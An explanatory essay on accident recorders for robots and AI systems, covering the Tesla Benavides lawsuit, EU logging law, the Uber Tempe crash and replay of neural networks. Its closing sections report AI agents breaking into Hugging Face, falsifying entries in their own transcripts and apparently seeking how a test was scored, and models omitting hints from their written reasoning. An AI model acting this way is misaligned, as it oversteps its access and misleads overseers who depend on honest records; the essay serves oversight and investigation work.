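The 2017 paper recommended the recorder as a way to establish accountability, whereas the 2020 framework separates investigation from blame, as aviation does. The exoskeleton case shows how hard it is to separate them. Whether Paul pushed Mike is a question about safety, but in a real warehouse Paul could lose his job over the answer. The investigators also found that he had clearly breached company safety rules. A worker who expected his employer to read such findings would probably say less in the interview.

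One solution is to protect what people tell safety investigators and let courts have the log itself. American law similarly keeps the NTSB's conclusions about the cause of an air accident out of lawsuits for damages, but lets claimants use the underlying facts. Somebody would also have to decide who investigates robot accidents. Winfield and colleagues suggest a team of five: an independent lead investigator, independent experts on robots and on how people interact with them, a senior manager from the place of the accident, and a senior engineer from the manufacturer. The manager and engineer know the setting and the robot best, but they also represent the organisations with the most to lose.

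### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

A lawsuit over a crash in Florida shows what can happen when a manufacturer controls the data. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went past a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

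Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have key data from the crash. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the plaintiffs hired an outside expert, who recovered the data from a chip in the car's computer. Tesla then acknowledged that its servers had held a copy all along, but denied hiding it on purpose. In the 2016 Williston crash, Tesla had supplied its data to a federal agency. In this case, private claimants sought the data, and they got it because the chip had survived and they could find someone able to read it.

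In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the American site Electrek. Tesla's appeal was pending in July 2026, when the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages. They object to the size of the award and its effect on innovation.

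The case supports Winfield's complaint about dependence on manufacturers, but a recorder alone would not have prevented the dispute. The car recorded the crash and sent a copy of the log to the manufacturer. If it had also deposited a hash of the log with a third party, the plaintiffs could have proved from the start that the data had existed, but they would still have needed a right to see the data.

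Researchers who study recorders in cars are also concerned about access to the data. In *What's missing from this picture?*, Ten Holter, Kunze and colleagues (2024) examined the technology, people and institutions involved with recorders in autonomous vehicles, and asked how useful present regulations are for defining safety-critical situations. They recommend ways to close the gaps, and warn that storing and using the data carries ethical and legal risks, as does lacking the data. A related Oxford project, described in the Responsible Technology Institute's *RoAD (Responsible AV Data)*, found that the recorders may not hold enough data, or the right data, for an investigation, especially after a collision or near miss with a pedestrian or cyclist. Drivers and their lawyers may also struggle to get the data that exist.

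### Independent audits

Audits could give outsiders access before anything goes wrong. In *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues propose that independent auditors check highly automated systems much as accountants check a company's books. The auditors would look for a risk assessment done before the system goes into use, an audit trail like that of a flight recorder, and adherence to local laws. Each audit rule would have a yes-or-no answer. Winfield and Jirotka are co-authors, as are a former NTSB chairman and an employee of the reinsurer Swiss Re.

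Falco and colleagues want more openness than there is in aviation, where airlines report individual incidents voluntarily and the public sees only analyses of the combined data. They want mandatory publication of anonymised recorder data, including near misses, so that independent researchers can study it. But Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021) reports that the group does not call for government mandates and relies on insurers, courts and customers to pressure companies. On those terms, it seems publication could be mandatory only as a condition of insurance.

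Stanford HAI adds that companies would have to publish information from interviews too. People might then speak less frankly, even if the companies removed their names, and safety investigators depend on frank answers. The log from Rose's flat would also be difficult to anonymise, because its record of an elderly woman's movements and her robot's failures could identify her to anyone who knew about the accident.

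An auditor can confirm that a robot has a working recorder and that the manufacturer keeps the data. But a person injured in an accident needs the robot's log of that accident, which a certificate from an earlier audit doesn't provide.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the broadest duty to keep logs. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers, such as a care home that uses the system. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period.

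These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers.

The Act goes further than the 2017 proposal by setting a minimum period for keeping logs, since an EBB overwrites its oldest data whenever it is full. At the rate in the draft standard, six months of motor and sensor records would need only about 2 gigabytes. Pictures would need nearly a terabyte, but the Act does not require them. The Act requires less than the proposal in what the log must contain. For most systems, Article 12 states the purposes of logging but does not list the data to record, so it does not expressly require the sensor readings, decisions and motor commands that investigators used in Bristol.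 The logging requirement also applies only to high-risk systems, whereas Winfield wanted a recorder in every robot. A person who uses a robot privately at home is not a deployer under the Act, so Rose would have no duty to keep any logs.

The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027, comes closer to the idea of a decision record. Autonomous machines whose behaviour can evolve must record data on their software's safety-related decisions, and manufacturers must design them so that the data remain available for a year, far longer than any period in the 2017 proposal. Records of safety software installed after the machine went on sale must be available for five years, which would show which version was running. But the regulation restricts the purpose of these records to showing that the machine meets its safety requirements, in response to a reasoned request from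 a national authority. It gives accident investigators and injured people no access of their own.

In road vehicles, UN Regulation 157 requires a recorder for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car themselves under certain conditions. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 in the countries that apply it, but the United States does not. The recorder, called a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), records events such as the system switching on or off, asking the driver to take over, or beginning an emergency manoeuvre, so an investigator can tell whether the car or the driver was in control. The data must survive a serious crash, and the manufacturer must protect them against manipulation. The regulation is stricter on both points than the 2022 draft standard.

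But the regulation requires much less data than Winfield and Jirotka propose. The DSSAD need not store camera footage or the reason the car braked. An ordinary event data recorder may not fill the gap. According to TRL's *Preparing for UN ADS regulation*, it typically starts only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags, and hitting a pedestrian may not deploy them. The regulation also would not have helped in the Benavides case, even if the crash had happened in Europe, because Autopilot is a driver-assistance system and leaves the driver responsible throughout.

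Regulation 157 leaves rules on data access to national law. Germany's Road Traffic Act has required similar data since 2017, and obliges a car's registered keeper to arrange for third parties to receive the data if they need it for a legal claim after an accident. For robots, the EU's new Product Liability Directive may help claimants more than the logging rules do. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and lets a court order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence to a claimant with a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The court can only order disclosure of evidence the manufacturer has, and the directive does not oblige anyone to fit a recorder.

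## Recording systems that learn

When a robot follows programmed rules, its ethical black box can log the rule it applied. A neural network has no such rule to log. It computes a label or a movement from sensor readings and millions of weights, numbers set during training. A recorder can store the readings and the result, so an investigator can learn what the robot did but not why.

Winfield and Jirotka conceded in 2018 that examining a trained network to find out why it made a particular decision was "more or less impossible", and that the problem might be intractable. They thought designers could avoid it by using algorithmic methods instead of networks. That is feasible for a vacuum cleaner with a few behaviours, but it was never realistic for driverless cars, because nobody has written rules by hand that recognise pedestrians as reliably as a trained network does. They also noted that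 safety checks usually assume a system's behaviour stays the same, so a robot that goes on learning may invalidate its safety certificate.

Three years later, Winfield and colleagues described how the drafters of IEEE 7001 had struggled with the same problem. They asked whether a system is transparent if people can inspect all its parts and still not understand its behaviour. Level 4 for accident investigators requires the reasons for decisions, which a network may be unable to supply. They argued that assessing such systems is still useful because it exposes this gap. A hospital choosing a robot can then buy a different one or restrict what it does, but the assessment doesn't help an investigator after an accident. The drafters also doubted explanations that a system generates itself, because these are interpretations and can introduce new errors.

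### Timeline, replay and explanation

A log can support three kinds of analysis. A timeline lists what the robot sensed, decided and did, in order. A replay runs the same version of the model on the recorded inputs to reproduce the model's output. An explanation identifies what in the inputs or the model caused that output.

An ordinary EBB log gives a timeline for both learned and programmed systems. Replay requires more data, but it lets an investigator change one input and run the model again. Suppose a care robot's network failed to recognise a woman lying on the floor. If it recognises her once the investigator brightens the image, poor light probably contributed to the failure. The investigator can learn this without interpreting the network's weights, but may need to examine its training data to find out why it was so sensitive to light.

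For a replay, someone has to keep:

- the inputs exactly as the model received them, with anything it remembered from earlier moments;
- the version of the model, including its weights;
- the random seeds, which are the starting numbers for any random choices the software makes;
- the software versions and settings, and the type of hardware.

The draft standard's one camera image every 10 seconds would omit most of what a vision network receives. JPEG compression also discards fine detail, so the network may give a different answer on the stored image, especially if two answers scored almost equally the first time. A recorder could avoid the compression problem by storing the uncompressed image that the network receives after the software has shrunk it. A common input size for image classifiers is 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150 kilobytes uncompressed. At ten images a second, the last hour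 would take up 5.4 gigabytes.

The hardware can also make a replay differ from the original run. Computers round their results, so the order of an addition matters. In standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the machine adds the first two numbers first, and 0.6 if it starts with the last two. A graphics processor divides a sum among many small units, and the order can vary from run to run. The difference is usually harmless, but it can change the outcome when two options are nearly tied, and in a language model one changed word can alter everything that follows. Engineers can often force a fixed order, though this makes the system somewhat slower. Otherwise, the investigator should run the replay many times and report how often the logged decision recurs.

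Some robots, such as the fictional teddy bear RoboTED, depend on a remote server to run the model that generates their conversation. If the provider withdraws the model, the toy's log still contains the words, but nobody can run the conversation again. Recording the model's name isn't enough, since a provider can change the model and keep the name. The toy maker would need a contract that obliges the provider to keep old versions for at least as long as the toy maker keeps the logs.

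### A robot whose weights change every day

Replay is even harder if the robot keeps learning. Suppose a care robot trains every night on what it saw during the day. Its network has 1 billion weights of 2 bytes each, so a full copy takes up 2 gigabytes.

| What the robot stores each night | Space for a year |
|---|---|
| A full copy of the weights | 730 GB |
| New values of the 10 million weights that changed | 9.3 GB, including one starting copy |
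| The 1,000 training images, at 100 KB each | 38.5 GB, including one starting copy |

Storing only the changed weights saves a lot of space if the training adjusts a small part of the network, here 1%. To rebuild the model as it was on a given day, an investigator loads the starting copy and writes in the new values, applying each night's changes in order if different weights changed each time. If the training adjusts all 1 billion weights, the changes take up as much space as full copies.

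The training images are a poor basis for replay. An investigator would have to repeat every night's training exactly, and small rounding differences could build up over the months. The archive would also be full of pictures of someone's home. But the images might show why the robot's behaviour changed, which the weights alone would not. For example, they might show that a grandchild had spent a week playing on the carpet, and the robot might have learned from this to ignore people on the floor.

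The robot does not need to keep a year of versions to replay a recent accident. The 32-gigabyte card in the earlier example held six days of pictures, and six nightly copies of this network would add 12 gigabytes. At that size, keeping full copies is simpler.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was sitting at the wheel. Investigators used the car's data to build a timeline, which they published in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). In outline, it shows how the system labelled the woman and where it expected her to go:

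| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane, or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

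The system predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the earlier positions. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. As the woman walked across the road, the system therefore treated her as a series of new objects, each either stationary or travelling alongside the car.

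The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, because Uber had designed it to wait out of concern about false alarms. By then the system could not avoid a crash within its braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to lessen an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

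Investigators could find this out without examining the inside of a neural network, because Uber's engineers had written the rules about discarded positions, stationary objects and the one-second delay, and the log showed when each rule applied. But investigators also needed Uber to describe the rules. The chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division was in the group that produced the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and removed the delay.

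The investigation does not explain why the system classified a pedestrian as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. The NTSB wrote that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. But the same report also describes a system that could recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not predict that they would cross. That design gap explains why the system predicted the wrong path for her, but not why it mislabelled her. The bicycle at her side may have caused the misclassification. Investigators could not test this from a timeline, but they could by removing the bicycle from the sensor data and replaying it through the same software.

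In a different experiment, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. It told the NTSB that this version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and started to brake more than 4 seconds before it. The result suggests that better software could have prevented the death, but it doesn't show which of the new version's many changes mattered. Running the original version with only the rule about earlier positions changed would have been more informative, and someone other than Uber should have run the test.

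Other records let the NTSB check parts of the story. Motion data stored by Volvo's own control modules agreed with Uber's but could not confirm the labels. The operator said that just before the crash she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let her report unusual events. The tablet's data showed no such activity, and records from a streaming service showed that a video had been playing on her phone throughout the trip. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors, and it could reach those findings without knowing how the classifier worked.

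The design of Uber's system also helped, because one part of the software labelled objects and another planned the car's movements, so the labels passed between them could be recorded. A network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking may produce no such labels. The recording rate mattered too. At the draft standard's rate of one entry every 2 seconds, a recorder would have made only two or three entries between the first detection and the impact, and would have missed most of the label changes.

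### Language models that write down their reasons

A robot or software agent run by a language model leaves a log that people can read. It contains the prompts, the tool calls (commands to search a database or move an arm, for example) and often the reasoning the model writes before it acts. This reasoning looks like the reason to be recorded in the draft standard's decision field, but it may leave out what actually determined the decision.

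In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. In the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the rest, the written reasoning led to the answer without mentioning what had changed it. An investigator with a single transcript could easily have missed the omission. The researchers could detect it because they had also run the question without the hint, just as an investigator might replay an accident with one input changed.

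Both models are now old, and a model can answer a multiple-choice question without writing out its reasoning. Longer tasks may be different. The *June 2026 progress report* from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, found that the most advanced ones relied on natural-language reasoning for hard tasks. A model that needs written steps can't easily leave them out, but it could still fail to mention a small influence that requires none, such as a guess at what the user wants to hear.

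### What investigators of AI agents need

In July 2026, METR published a proposal for independent investigations of agents that violate their users' or developers' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would need complete transcripts, or access to the environments in which the agents worked, and interviews with staff. They would also need to run the models in similar situations and search the training data for similar behaviour. A more thorough investigation would remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changed. A flight recorder supplies only the transcripts. METR wants the rest to find out why a model was disposed to act as it did.

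METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) shows how much of this an inquiry can get in practice. It concerns the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

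The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, although the 2022 draft requires a time in every record, even for a small robot. METR had to reconstruct the times, and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity. In about 7% of all transcripts, agents had falsified some entries, so that the recorded command was not the one that had run. The cases METR found were small tests, and it could not rule out subtler ones. A hash chain would not have exposed the falsified entries, because they were already false when first recorded.

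Three people also could not read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). They delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. METR did not notice them lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

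### How firmly the records establish a motive

According to early accounts, which The Decoder repeated, the agents wanted to steal the solutions to a test. METR concluded that they "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how the test was scored. The agents' reasoning and messages support METR's conclusion quite well. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so solutions would have been of little use to them. They also wrote openly about faking their records, which suggests that they were not writing their reasoning to reassure a reader.

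Still, a motive that the agents never wrote down would be missing from the transcripts, just as the hints were missing in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Researchers could test the conclusion by putting the same model in a similar situation, where it could obtain either the solutions or the scoring method, and seeing which it went after. METR couldn't do this with the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

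A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* on the forum LessWrong called for a neutral investigator to have "NTSB-level access". The Tempe case suggests asking for more, since Uber prepared the data playback and ran the simulation itself.

### Explaining a preserved model later

OpenAI's encrypted model still exists, so somebody could study it in future with better tools. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a network do, aims to provide such tools. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes what some neurons, the small units that make up a network, respond to in an image classifier. Some detect curves, and one detects cars by combining signals for windows, wheels and bodywork. Another responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which makes its part in a decision harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity*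 (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found that in a small language model, certain combinations of neurons correspond to single concepts more clearly than individual neurons do.

Winfield and Jirotka's verdict of "more or less impossible" now looks too pessimistic. An investigator who replayed an accident could list the neurons that were active and switch some of them off to see whether the decision changed. This is still far from a routine method. These studies examined an image classifier and a small language model, and a network that labels objects from a car's laser scans may be harder to interpret. A decision can also depend on thousands of neurons, and an investigator who knew what each one does would not immediately know why together they produced the wrong answer.

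Later inspection is possible only if somebody keeps the model and its exact inputs. The recorder does not need to store the activity of every neuron, because a replay can recompute it, provided that the replay also reproduces the logged decision. For the care robot with 1 billion weights, the version running at the time of an accident would take up 2 gigabytes. That is small enough to preserve after every serious accident, with an encrypted copy held by someone other than the manufacturer.

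The software in the Tempe car was version 2018.071.3p1, according to the NTSB. Uber sold its self-driving division to Aurora in 2021. If a working copy of that version and the sensor data from the crash have survived, researchers could still try to find out why the software never recognised a woman with a bicycle as a pedestrian.
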